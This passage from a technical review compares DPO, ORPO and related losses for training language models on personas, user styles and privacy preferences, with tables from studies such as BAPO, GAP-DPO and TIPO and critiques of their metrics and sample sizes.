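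ORPO's SFT term probably explains the difference, since it provides some of the imitation training that DPO needs beforehand. In persona training, which baseline looks stronger could therefore depend on the amount of SFT on the persona's own replies. Skipping this stage probably favours ORPO, while doing it thoroughly probably favours DPO.

SFT on the chosen responses is also worth reporting as a baseline. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) trained models to fill gaps in code. ORPO and SFT scored within one point of each other on exact matches, so ORPO gained almost nothing from the rejected completions. DPO collapsed on the same pairs, which the paper attributes partly to completions that continued past the gap.

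### New domains and varied answers

A persona trained on one kind of conversation should carry over to others. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied this kind of transfer for general quality in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on preferences between Reddit summaries and tested it on news articles, using an AI judge to compare its summaries with human-written ones. DPO's win rate fell 31.8 points, from 89.9 per cent on Reddit to 58.1 per cent on news. ORPO's fell 25.7 points, from 61.0 per cent to 35.3 per cent. DPO therefore did better on news despite its larger drop.

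The training data for the new domain generally mattered more than the choice of loss. When training instead used pairs of news summaries in which a larger model had written the chosen one, DPO reached 78.5 per cent on news and ORPO 82.4 per cent. But the summaries became less varied. About a tenth followed a stock pattern, copied from the larger model, that began "The article discusses".

Karouzos and colleagues also sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured how much their meanings differed. The score was 0.46 after SFT, 0.32 after ORPO and 0.24 after DPO, so ORPO's summaries for the same prompt were more varied than DPO's. Hong and colleagues found the opposite with Phi-2 and Llama-2. The tasks, models and training lengths differ too much to say why, but neither method is reliably more repetitive. This weakens the earlier reason for expecting a mixture of styles to be hard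 to see in ORPO's output.

### Why helpfulness scores may not carry over to personas

A general judge applies the same preferences to every answer, regardless of the user. Suppose it always prefers friendly replies to terse ones. One model is friendly to everyone, while another is terse with Ana and friendly with Ben. If each user sends the same number of prompts, the first model wins on general helpfulness, because the judge prefers all its replies to Ana and has no reason to prefer either model's replies to Ben. But Ana picks a friendly reply over a terse one only 12 per cent of the time, while Ben does so 88 per cent of the time. On average, the first model therefore gives users the style they would pick 50 per cent of the time, and the second does so 88 per cent of the time.

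A method that changes a model very little can also score well on helpfulness benchmarks. In the study by Yao and colleagues, the untrained Mistral scored 7.41 on MT-Bench and the ORPO model scored 7.42. A model that kept its default style completely would do well on that test but fail at any persona that differs from the default. A model that fully adopts a blunt persona, meanwhile, may lose points with a judge who likes warmth.

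Karouzos and colleagues measured how much a general judge can miss. They trained models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on questions from a cooking forum. Some of the answers treated cooking as an engineering problem, and the general judge still rated them as helpful. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong community's style, the win rate of DPO trained on the engineering forum fell from 61.5 to 57.6 per cent, while the win rate of DPO trained on synthetic cooking pairs rose from 75.5 to 79.0 per cent. The gap between the two models grew from 14 points to 21, so the general judge had missed about a third of the larger gap.

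## Direct comparisons on writing style and individual reviewers

Two studies have trained models with both DPO and ORPO to write for particular tastes. DPO came out ahead in both, but neither tested directly whether the models wrote in the intended style. One measured how the models ranked existing responses, and the other measured how many words their reviews shared with what a customer had really written. (Lin and colleagues' comparison, on an agent with privacy preferences, is about actions rather than text.)

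### Six styles and four domains

Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) made the earlier comparison in *BAPO*, a few months after ORPO appeared. They used Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained with SFT and DPO to be helpful and safe. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each preference, with one pass through the data.

AI models wrote and labelled both datasets. P-Soups has six styles in three opposed pairs: language for a primary-school child or for a PhD student, concise or fully detailed answers, and a friendly or an unfriendly manner. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) built it for *Personalized Soups* by having a language model write responses in these styles and asking GPT-4 which of two fitted a given style better. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) made the other dataset, DSP (domain-specific preference), for *Everyone Deserves A Reward*. They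 had ChatGPT answer 13,000 prompts as an experienced practitioner in each of four fields: academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. For the academic preference, the academic answer counts as chosen, and the other three answers and a generic one count as rejected, although no academic compared them.

Lee and colleagues removed the style instructions from the P-Soups prompts, so each adapter had to learn its style from the pairs alone. They measured personalisation by reward accuracy on held-out pairs. DPO averaged 93.2 per cent on the six styles and 87.1 per cent on the four domains, compared with 84.6 and 79.2 per cent for ORPO.

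Lee and colleagues give no accuracy for the untrained model, which would matter for ORPO because its natural ranking score does not start at zero. The design of the data partly makes up for this, since in their version of P-Soups each response counts as chosen for its own style and as rejected for the others. A model unaffected by training would therefore average about 50 per cent across the six styles, so both methods clearly taught the model something. The gap between the methods is harder to interpret, because the paper defines accuracy as whether the policy prefers the chosen response. This could refer to raw probability or to probability relative to the reference model, and the choice could favour either method.

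Lower accuracy also doesn't show that ORPO's models wrote less in the target style. Because ORPO is mostly SFT at small values of $\lambda$, it could teach a style well and still rank pairs less reliably than DPO. *POPI* (2025), which proposes another personalisation method, likewise notes that fine-tuning directly optimises the margins that determine accuracy but only indirectly affects the judged quality of the text. This comparison therefore doesn't establish which method learns an unusual style more easily.

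Lee and colleagues also did not compare the adapters with an untrained model prompted with the style. Jang and colleagues included this baseline when they tested methods based on reinforcement learning. With GPT-4 as the judge, prompting alone won 51.7 per cent of its comparisons on average, and the best method won 55.2 per cent. With human judges, the figures were 44.7 and 58.7 per cent, so GPT-4's judgements understated the benefit of training.

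### What the models forgot

The study's main purpose was to measure what a model loses when it learns a preference. The table gives average scores across the adapters. PIQA tests common sense about physical situations, and SIQA tests it about social ones. ARC-Challenge and Science QA test school science, and MMLU is a large set of exam questions. The last three rows come from HHH-Alignment, which tests whether a model prefers helpful, harmless and honest answers.

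| Test | Before training | DPO, styles | ORPO, styles | DPO, domains | ORPO, domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 78.0 | 77.0 | 66.6 | 77.6 | 66.6 |
| SIQA | 72.0 | 69.7 | 61.5 | 70.2 | 61.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.9 | 81.6 | 71.5 | 81.7 | 71.5 |
| Science QA | 79.8 | 78.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Commonsense QA | 46.0 | 68.7 | 60.7 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 47.7 | 49.2 | 51.2 | 49.9 | 51.1 |
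| MMLU, social sciences | 62.7 | 65.7 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 69.9 |
| MMLU, humanities | 55.4 | 53.7 | 50.5 | 54.1 | 50.5 |
| MMLU, other | 65.3 | 64.8 | 65.1 | 66.3 | 65.1 |
| Helpful | 84.7 | 81.4 | 81.9 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| Harmless | 89.7 | 87.9 | 83.6 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| Honest | 80.3 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 80.7 | 77.1 |

On the first four tests, style training lowered scores by about 11 points on average with ORPO and about one point with DPO. This matches the expectation that ORPO would lose more of the model's earlier abilities.

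It is less clear that the model lost knowledge, since ORPO beat both DPO and the untrained model on two parts of MMLU. Lee and colleagues infer that a reference model preserves old knowledge but hinders the learning of new knowledge. That seems unlikely for style data, which teach little social science, and ORPO also did worse than DPO on the humanities. ORPO may instead have damaged the model's ability to answer in the format a test requires. Lee and colleagues gave the model five worked examples with each MMLU question, which could restore the format, and mention none for the other tests. This explanation would fit Liu and colleagues' survey, where ORPO hurt instruction-following more than knowledge.

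The differences in honesty and harmlessness are weaker evidence. HHH-Alignment has only about 60 questions in each category, so one question is worth about 1.7 points. On the styles, ORPO trailed by less than one question on honesty and by between two and three on harmlessness. On the domains, it was slightly ahead on harmlessness and about two questions behind on honesty.

The losses also depended on the preference. With DPO, training for literature lowered the Science QA score much more than training for academia did. The concise style lowered the humanities score more than the friendly style did. The friendly style did the most visible damage to honesty, while the academic preference improved it. Forgetting increased with the number of adapter parameters.

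### Keeping the original answers likely

To find out why models trained with DPO forgot, Lee and colleagues had Phi-3-mini answer each training prompt before personalisation, then tracked the probability of those original answers during training. The chosen responses quickly became more likely and then levelled off. The rejected responses became less likely, and so did the original answers, even though the original answers were in none of the training pairs. Nothing in DPO's loss counteracted this. The probability of the original answers fell more for the styles than for the domains.

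BAPO (base-anchored preference optimisation) adds a term to keep those answers likely. With $y_b$ for the original answer,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BAPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+5\,\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}\right).$$

The added term is zero as long as the original answer is at least as likely as before. If its log-probability falls from −70 to −72, the term adds 10 to a DPO loss that started at 0.693. As written, this anchor is very strong. At DPO's usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the DPO gradient on each response has a coefficient of at most 0.1, whereas the anchor pushes the original answer back up with a coefficient of 5. The extra computation is modest, because developers can generate the original answers once and store them.

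After style training with the anchor, Phi-3-mini scored 78.0 on PIQA, the same as before training, and 80.6 on honesty. The paper gives an example of the kind of error the anchor is meant to prevent. A user asks how much water to add to a melon to make a watermelon, and the original model explains that this is impossible. After DPO training for literature, the model recommends a cup of water per pound of melon, in flowery language. The BAPO model's answer is just as flowery but still corrects the user.

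A fall in the original answer's probability is sometimes desirable, however. If Ana wants terse replies, a long default reply should become less likely. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor can conflict with a preference, for instance when a user wants risky humour and the original answer is harmless. Reward accuracy would probably not reveal this conflict because the original answer is not in the preference pair, so a BAPO model could rank all of Ana's pairs correctly and still write in its default style.

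They also argue on theoretical grounds that anchoring makes preferences easier to learn. If a personal taste depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, and the model already fully accounts for the rest, the error in estimating the taste grows with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$. This holds only if general quality and personal taste depend on entirely separate features, which is doubtful for a preference such as conciseness.

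### Oddities in the BAPO results

ORPO was at a disadvantage in this study because Phi-3-mini had already been trained with SFT and DPO. ORPO's SFT term then trained the model to imitate text from other models, which may have been worse than the text it already produced. Lee and colleagues also report one learning rate for all the adapters, which may not have suited ORPO.

ORPO's knowledge scores are strangely similar for the styles and the domains, although the two datasets differ in content and in the number of adapters. Six of the nine averages match to the decimal, and five of those six also have identical standard deviations. The other three averages differ by at most 0.4 points. DPO's averages match between the two datasets on only one test.

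Phi-3-mini's Commonsense QA score of 46.0 before training is also suspicious. Lee and colleagues report exactly the same score for Gemma-2B, a smaller model they used in a further test. DPO appears to raise Phi-3-mini's score by more than 22 points but slightly lowers Gemma's. If Phi-3-mini's true starting score were about 71, ORPO's 60.7 would be a loss of about ten points, in line with the other common-sense and science tests. In another table, the HHH scores of two further methods, IPO and DPOP, are identical on the domains, including the standard deviations. The July 2024 preprint of *BAPO* has the same entries, so they did not arise during revision. None of these oddities is a proven error, and some could be coincidences, but they make the ORPO rows a poor basis for precise claims.

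The Gemma-2B test also weakens the case for the anchor. On Phi-3-mini, BAPO's reward accuracy was 97.8 per cent on the styles and 97.0 per cent on the domains, well above DPO's. On Gemma-2B, the two methods tied at 95.4 per cent on the styles, and BAPO led by only 98.3 to 98.2 per cent on the domains. DPO's accuracy on the domains was 11 points higher on Gemma-2B, the smaller model, than on Phi-3-mini. This suggests that DPO was poorly tuned on Phi-3-mini, so its lead over ORPO there could also change with better settings. Lee and colleagues did not test ORPO on Gemma.

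### Reviews in a customer's own words

The second study used text by real people. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, compared five losses on writing Amazon reviews as a particular customer would. This was a preliminary experiment to choose a loss for their own method, GAP-DPO. Besides DPO and ORPO, they tried IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the responses, KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples, and CPO. (The paper cites a reinforcement-learning algorithm for CPO, but the context suggests the contrastive loss with the same initials.)

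The scores range from 0 to 1 and measure overlap with the customer's real review. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. METEOR also matches related word forms and gives more weight to how much of the real review is covered.

| Loss | Films: ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Music: ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
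| DPO | 0.355 | 0.154 | 0.275 | 0.371 | 0.165 | 0.275 |
| KTO | 0.352 | 0.156 | 0.257 | 0.364 | 0.166 | 0.256 |
| ORPO | 0.345 | 0.153 | 0.245 | 0.354 | 0.164 | 0.241 |
| CPO | 0.320 | 0.137 | 0.252 | 0.359 | 0.159 | 0.267 |
| IPO | 0.252 | 0.117 | 0.168 | 0.161 | 0.089 | 0.110 |

DPO beat ORPO on every measure, but by at most 0.002 in ROUGE-L. Its lead in ROUGE-1 was 0.010 for films and 0.018 for music, and it reached 0.03 only in METEOR. Jin and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. They conclude that the variants do not consistently outperform DPO, which is fair. KTO did about as well as DPO.

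The comparison has no row for SFT alone, so it does not show whether any of the losses improved on the starting model. In their main experiments, Jin and colleagues ran five passes of SFT before preference training. If they did the same here, they trained ORPO with its own SFT term after a separate SFT stage, and that combination did worst in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests.

### Which pairs to train on

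A customer's history contains the reviews that person wrote but no rejected alternatives, so researchers have to construct the pairs. Jin and colleagues argue that this choice can decide whether DPO helps at all. Their analysis starts from a utility $q(y)$, any score for how well a response suits the user, and estimates how much one DPO step on a pair would raise the average utility of what the model writes. When the policy is still close to the model that generated the responses, the estimate is proportional to

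$$\sigma(-z)\Big[q^+\big(\|g^+\|^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\big)-q^-\big(\|g^-\|^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\big)\Big].$$

Here $z$ is the pair's implicit reward margin, so $\sigma(-z)$ is DPO's usual weight. The plus and minus superscripts mark the chosen and rejected responses, and $g$ is the gradient of a response's log-probability. Jin and colleagues assume the two gradients are equally large and nearly unrelated, which reduces the estimate to $\sigma(-z)(q^+-q^-)$ times a constant. The best pair then has a large gap in utility between its responses, which the model does not yet rank confidently.

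Suppose three candidate reviews have utilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first and third have the largest utility gap, 0.3. If the model already separates them by a margin of 2, their weight is 0.12 and the pair scores 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.036. If the margin between the first and second is zero, their weight is 0.5 and the pair scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the method trains on the first and second instead.

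Yuan and colleagues, whose paper Jin and colleagues cite for these assumptions, showed that the gradients of the two responses in a pair can be strongly related. If the gradients are equally large, their overlap makes the estimated gain smaller but never negative. Unequal gradients are a bigger problem because they can make the estimate negative even when the chosen response has the higher utility. They are likely when one response is much longer than the other.

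In the experiments, Llama-2 7B generated ten candidates for each prompt, and the utility was ROUGE against the user's real text. The table shows ROUGE-1 on four tasks. Every row after the first two uses the DPO loss. Jin and colleagues ran simplified versions of two earlier methods, CoPE and DICE.

| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
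|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, shared | – | – | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| SFT, one adapter per user | – | – | 0.375 | 0.460 | 0.227 | 0.339 |
| Plain DPO | User's text | Random sample | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| CoPE | User's text | Sample with lowest implicit reward | 0.236 | 0.392 | 0.112 | 0.341 |
| DICE | Sample with highest implicit reward | Sample with lowest implicit reward | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
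| GAP-DPO | Better sample of selected pair | Worse sample of selected pair | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

On three of the four tasks, plain DPO did worse than the shared SFT model it started from. Its abstracts were often barely coherent. GPT-5 gave five of them an average of 2.8 out of 10 for quality, compared with 7.2 for the SFT model's. GAP-DPO, which uses the same loss as plain DPO, had the highest ROUGE-1 on every task.

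Part of that gain probably comes from the source of the chosen responses rather than the selection rule. DICE and GAP-DPO both train on two of the model's own samples, and DICE already beat plain DPO on all four tasks. GAP-DPO beat DICE by a further 0.03 to 0.07. The evaluation also favoured GAP-DPO because it used ROUGE, the same metric GAP-DPO used to select pairs.

The training settings may explain some of plain DPO's failure. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (Bu, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which introduced CoPE, used a learning rate a tenth as high and one or two passes instead of five. Its full method, which also changes how the model picks words when it writes, slightly beat per-user SFT on all five tasks. High learning rates do not always ruin DPO, however. *GRAVITY* (2025) used a still higher one for five passes, on synthetic pairs based on users' interests,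 values and personality, and an AI judge preferred the result to SFT's.

A cleaner test of pair selection changed only the rejected responses. On book reviews, plain DPO scored 0.360 in ROUGE-1 when the rejected text was another customer's real review and 0.332 when a model had written it. That difference of 0.028 is larger than DPO's lead over ORPO in the loss comparison. The effect is uncertain, however, because the paper's two tables for this dataset show an unexplained difference of about the same size for per-user SFT (0.339 and 0.365), which uses no rejected responses.

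Ma, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* that using other people's reviews as negatives wrongly penalises the task knowledge that all users share. If Ana and Ben both describe a film's plot accurately, treating Ben's review as rejected when training a model for Ana discourages accurate plot description as well as Ben's style.

The evidence supports a limited version of Jin and colleagues' argument, that how pairs are selected could easily matter more than whether the loss is DPO or ORPO. This does not hold for every loss, since IPO scored 0.21 below DPO on music reviews, a gap as large as any between the pair-selection methods.

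### What word overlap shows about style

Overlap scores such as ROUGE-1 rise when a model uses the same words as the user, whether those words reflect style or subject matter. Suppose Ana's real review is "Great record. Buy it." A model that writes "Superb album. Get it." matches her style but shares only one of her four words, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.25. "This is a great record and I would warmly urge everybody to buy it" is nothing like her style, but it scores 0.44 because it contains all four of her words.

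*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such scores detect style. Each measure was used to compare a reference text with two candidates, one of which should have been closer in style. ROUGE-1 scored the right candidate higher 86 per cent of the time when the other differed in both author and kind of writing, and 70 per cent when it differed only in author. When a model had written both candidates, one with a sample of the author's writing and one without, ROUGE-1 was right 61 per cent of the time and METEOR 55 per cent, close to guessing.

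The last of these tasks is the most like judging personalised models, and METEOR performed worst of the overlap scores on it. METEOR is also the measure on which DPO had its clearest lead over ORPO. Because it emphasises coverage, it can favour longer texts. In the main experiments, plain DPO had the highest METEOR score on book reviews and the lowest ROUGE-L, as one would expect from wordy reviews. DPO's lead over ORPO may therefore be partly due to length.

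An AI judge may not measure style reliably. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026) compared 32 measures with human ratings in ten languages, and style was the hardest quality to assess. No measure's correlation with the human style ratings exceeded 0.40. The correlation for GPT-5.5 was only 0.07, about the same as for a simple count of character edits.

Simple measures did better once the researchers calibrated them to human ratings in each language. The best individual measures of style scored 0.43 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average rating and 1 means agreeing with the consensus as well as a single human rater does. A combination of all the measures scored 0.78, but it also had to be calibrated to human ratings.

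## A direct comparison on an agent that acts under privacy preferences

When a persona determines what an agent does as well as how it writes, researchers can count the actions that fit the persona. Lin and colleagues did this in April 2026 for an agent that operates a phone. They put the persona in the prompt, so one model had to serve two opposed kinds of user, whereas the comparison in *BAPO* used a separate adapter for each style. They proposed a variant of DPO called TIPO (trajectory induced preference optimisation) and compared it with DPO and ORPO as baselines.

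### One task, done twice

The dataset has 151 tasks in eight categories, such as shopping, payments, browsing and backups. Eight annotators recorded each task twice on a phone, once as a privacy-first user and once as a utility-first user, who puts convenience ahead of privacy. This produced 302 trajectories (recorded sequences of steps) of about 27 steps each. Each step includes the action, such as a tap at certain coordinates, along with a screenshot, the screen layout and a text description. A second annotator checked each trajectory, and every pair had to contain at least one action that distinguishes the personas. Because the annotators were playing roles, the data reflect how they imagined such users, which may differ from how people with strong views on privacy use their phones.

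One task is to open a YouTube link in the Edge browser. The table gives a simplified, illustrative version of its two trajectories, based on the choices that Lin and colleagues describe for browsing tasks.

| Position | Privacy-first user | Utility-first user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open Edge | Open Edge |
| 2 | Switch to a private window | (placeholder) |
| 3 | Enter the link | Enter the link |
| 4 | Refuse tracking | Accept tracking |
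| 5 | Play the video | Play the video |
| 6 | Clear the browsing traces | (placeholder) |

The privacy-first user's trajectory has six steps and the utility-first user's has four. To compare them position by position, the researchers filled the gaps in the shorter trajectory with a placeholder for no action. They used a language model to help find the points where the trajectories diverge, and people checked the result. The persona in the prompt determines which trajectory is the chosen one.

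### How the methods scored

The model was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has three billion parameters and accepts images as well as text. It was used as a planner, writing the steps for a separate program to carry out. The scores compare these written steps with the human recordings, so they do not measure whether the steps would have left a phone in the right state.

Step success is the share of steps that match the human's in both type and meaning, so an agent that reaches the same goal through different steps scores lower. The compliance and non-compliance scores are based on four ratios that compare the agent's protective actions, and its convenient but riskier ones, with the human's for each persona. Persona distinction is again the share of tasks on which the agent adapts correctly to the persona. "Frozen" is the model without further training, given the persona in its prompt. All figures are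 percentages or on a similar scale, and higher is better for every measure except non-compliance.

| Method | Step success | Compliance | Non-compliance | Persona distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 39.29 | 40.72 | 83.73 | 48.15 |
| SFT | 65.17 | 36.86 | 34.71 | 59.26 |
| SFT, then DPO | 65.34 | 31.94 | 30.74 | 59.26 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 65.48 | 30.58 | 50.50 | 48.15 |
| SFT, then TIPO | 65.60 | 46.22 | 22.67 | 66.67 |

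The trained methods differ little in step success, and even the lowest, SimPO, scored 64.11. The two personas share most of their steps, so an agent can match the human on nearly two thirds of steps and still get the privacy decisions wrong.

Neither DPO nor ORPO beat the SFT model they started from on compliance, nor did CPO, SimPO or IPO. DPO's persona distinction was the same as SFT's, and ORPO's was no higher than that of the untrained model, which relied only on the prompt.

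The four ratios behind the compliance scores give a clearer picture of what went wrong.

| Method | Privacy-first: protective (higher is better) | Privacy-first: risky (lower is better) | Utility-first: protective (lower is better) | Utility-first: convenient (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 16.13 | 88.89 | 78.57 | 65.31 |
| SFT | 35.60 | 37.04 | 32.38 | 38.12 |
| DPO | 28.20 | 14.81 | 46.67 | 35.67 |
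| ORPO | 17.26 | 54.32 | 46.67 | 43.90 |
| TIPO | 42.85 | 29.63 | 15.71 | 49.59 |

For the privacy-first persona, DPO reduced risky actions more than any other method, including TIPO, but it also reduced protective actions below SFT's level. This resembles DPO's tendency to make rejected responses less likely without making the chosen ones more likely, although Lin and colleagues did not report the probabilities needed to confirm it. ORPO moved the agent's protective score most of the way back to the untrained model's and made the agent riskier than SFT had.

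ORPO's SFT term had less to add here because every method had already been through SFT on the same trajectories. Without that earlier training, one might expect the opposite result, since the term should help a model learn unfamiliar behaviour.

### Few decisive steps, many placeholders

Lin and colleagues blame the structure of the pairs. Only a few steps in a long trajectory express a privacy preference, and the many neutral steps can obscure them. The placeholders also add noise.

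If the chosen and rejected steps are identical and the input screen is the same, DPO's margin is zero whatever the parameters are, so the pair has no effect. But two recordings of the same step rarely match exactly. One person may tap a few pixels to the left of where another did, or the descriptions may use different words. DPO then trains the model as if the persona explained these accidental differences. ORPO does the same, and its SFT term also trains the model to imitate every neutral step.

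Placeholders cause the most trouble for the utility-first persona. At positions 2 and 6 in the example, its "chosen" action is to do nothing, which is an artefact of the alignment rather than something a user did. ORPO's SFT term would teach the model to write these placeholders directly. CPO also has an SFT term and had the same persona distinction as ORPO, 48.15 per cent, while SimPO and IPO, which have no SFT term, reached 62.96 per cent. This is consistent with harm from imitating placeholders, but also with the poor results that Gorbatovski and colleagues got when they kept ORPO's SFT term after a separate SFT stage.

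### How TIPO changes the loss

TIPO gives each pair of aligned steps a weight and a gate. The weight depends on how differently the two steps score on a list of privacy-related actions:

$$\alpha_t=\text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{Score}(s_t^+)-\text{Score}(s_t^-)}{\Delta_{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $s_t^+$ and $s_t^-$ are the chosen and rejected steps at position $t$, and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference in score. The clip function replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weight falls for less important steps. The scores come from hand-written rules, with a language model helping to recognise differently worded actions as the same. The gate $m_t$ is 0 if the chosen step is a placeholder and 1 otherwise. With $z_t$ for DPO's margin on the pair of steps, the loss is

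$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TIPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1+e^{-m_t\alpha_t z_t}\big)\big].$$

Because $\log(1+e^{-z})$ equals $-\log\sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss when the gate and the weight are both 1.

Suppose that, for a privacy-first user, a protective action scores 2, a risky one −2 and anything else 0, with the signs reversed for a utility-first user. Let $\Delta_{\max}$ be 4 and $\gamma$ be 1. In the YouTube example, refusing tracking has a weight of 1 under the privacy-first persona, switching to a private window and clearing the traces each have a weight of 0.5, and the three neutral steps have a weight of 0. Under the utility-first persona, accepting tracking has a weight of 1, and the gate removes positions 2 and 6. Training therefore uses three of the six positions for the privacy-first persona and only one for the utility-first persona.

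A weight of 0 makes the loss on that pair a constant 0.693 with no gradient, so TIPO relies on the earlier SFT stage for the neutral parts of a task. A weight of 0.5 is equivalent to halving $\beta$ for that step. The updates start half as large but shrink more slowly as the margin grows.

The ablation, in which Lin and colleagues removed one component at a time, shows what each contributes.

| Version | Step success | Privacy-first: protective | Utility-first: convenient | Compliance | Persona distinction |
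|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.34 | 28.20 | 35.67 | 31.94 | 59.26 |
| Gate only | 65.26 | 29.84 | 41.20 | 35.52 | 59.26 |
| Weights only | 65.59 | 40.54 | 37.32 | 38.93 | 62.96 |
| TIPO (both) | 65.60 | 42.85 | 49.59 | 46.22 | 66.67 |

Each used alone, the weighting mainly helps the privacy-first persona and the gate mainly helps the utility-first one. The gate's effect makes sense because the utility-first trajectory is usually the one with gaps. Together they raise compliance by 14.3 points, more than the sum of their separate gains (10.6). Step success is only 0.34 points lower without the weighting, though the paper describes this as a clear loss.

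### Does DPO need trajectories of equal length?

Ordinary DPO can compare responses of any length because it sums the token log-probabilities of each response separately. Exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), an earlier method for agents, applies DPO to whole trajectories this way, without padding. TIPO needs the placeholders only because it compares trajectories step by step.

Unequal lengths do cause a problem in theory, as Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*. In ordinary DPO the partition function $Z(x)$ cancels, but an agent's partition function depends on its current state, meaning everything it has done and seen so far. Once two trajectories diverge, their states differ and the terms no longer cancel. Shi and colleagues replace DPO's KL penalty with one on how often the agent reaches each combination of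 state and action. This leaves a single constant $Z$ for all steps, but a longer trajectory still contains more copies of it. Without discounting, the leftover term is

$$(T_w-T_l)\,\beta\log Z,$$

where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of steps in the chosen and rejected trajectories. In the YouTube example it is $2\beta\log Z$ for the privacy-first persona and $-2\beta\log Z$ for the utility-first one.

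Their remedy, DMPO, normalises each trajectory's total reward by its length, which removes the leftover term. In the resulting loss, step $t$ of a trajectory with $T$ steps, counting from zero, has the weight

$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T},$$

where $\gamma$ is now a discount factor below 1, unrelated to TIPO's $\gamma$. This suits privacy tasks badly. At $\gamma=0.9$, switching to a private window as the second of six steps has a weight of 0.79, while clearing the traces at the end has a weight of 0.13. Privacy-first users often do their protective work last, by logging out or deleting a history. *SDPO* (2025), on agents in social conversations, also objects to the discount on theoretical grounds, because every combination of state and action should count equally in the sum.

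If the phone always responded to the same actions in the same way, none of this would be necessary. One could treat the whole trajectory as a single long response to the task, and $Z(x)$ would cancel as usual, whatever the trajectories' lengths. Real apps are less predictable because pop-ups and recommendations change between visits. Still, the theoretical problem may be small for many phone tasks, and DPO on whole, unpadded trajectories would have been a useful extra baseline for TIPO.

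### How firm the ranking is

Judging by the persona distinction percentages, the test set seems to have been very small. Every score fits a whole number of successes out of 27 tasks, with 13 for Frozen and ORPO, 16 for SFT and DPO, and 18 for TIPO. A test set of 54 would also fit, but only if every method happened to have an even number of successes.

TIPO's results by category support the smaller number. Its persona distinction was 66.67 per cent on browsing and interaction, 80 per cent on accounts and files, and 62.5 per cent on transactions. These figures fit 18 successes in 27 tasks only if the categories contain six, five and sixteen tasks respectively. Weighting the categories by those task counts also reproduces TIPO's protective score for the privacy-first persona almost exactly (42.84 against 42.85). The same weighting gives an overall step success of 67.0 instead of the reported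 65.6, so that measure may use a different average.

On this reading, TIPO leads DPO by two tasks and ORPO by five, and its 80 per cent on accounts and files is four tasks out of five. Even if TIPO succeeded on every task that ORPO did, plus five more, two equally good methods would produce such a one-sided result by chance one time in 16. For DPO's three-task lead over ORPO, the same calculation gives one time in four. Lin and colleagues give no margins of error. The gaps in compliance are larger, but if they rest on the same few tasks, a few unusual trajectories could change them substantially.

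ORPO was also at a disadvantage. Hong and colleagues designed it to train in a single stage, but here it followed SFT and used what the paper calls consistent training settings for all methods. The ORPO row is therefore weak evidence of how ORPO would perform from the untrained model with its own learning rate, which the experiment did not test.

TIPO also had information that the baselines lacked. Its weights come from a scored list of privacy-related actions, and the compliance measures count actions in predefined protective and convenient categories. The paper's main text describes the two sets of rules in similar terms and does not make clear whether they are separate. If they overlap, TIPO concentrates its training on the same actions that the evaluation counts. That is sensible for a developer who knows what a persona cares about, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes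 from the list and how much from the loss. Giving SFT and ORPO the same step weights would help to answer this, as would asking privacy-minded people to judge the trajectories without seeing the rules.

### Comparing actions from the same screen

Aligned steps have another weakness that TIPO's gate does not address. After two trajectories diverge, the agent may see a different screen in each. By position 4 in the example, one user is in a private window and the other is not. In a longer task, the rejected action might be a tap on a button that isn't on the chosen trajectory's screen. A model can easily learn to reject that action without learning anything about privacy.

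Step-level DPO, in its original form, avoids this by comparing two next steps with the same history. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for mathematics. The method finds the first wrong step in a model's solution, keeps the correct steps before it, and has the model generate a correct replacement. It then applies the DPO loss, with the problem and the earlier steps as the prompt and the two versions of the next step as the responses. About 10,000 such pairs raised the accuracy of models with more than 70 billion parameters by nearly 3 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems. Chosen steps written by the model itself worked better than ones written by people or GPT-4, which may be a reason not to train a phone agent on human recordings.

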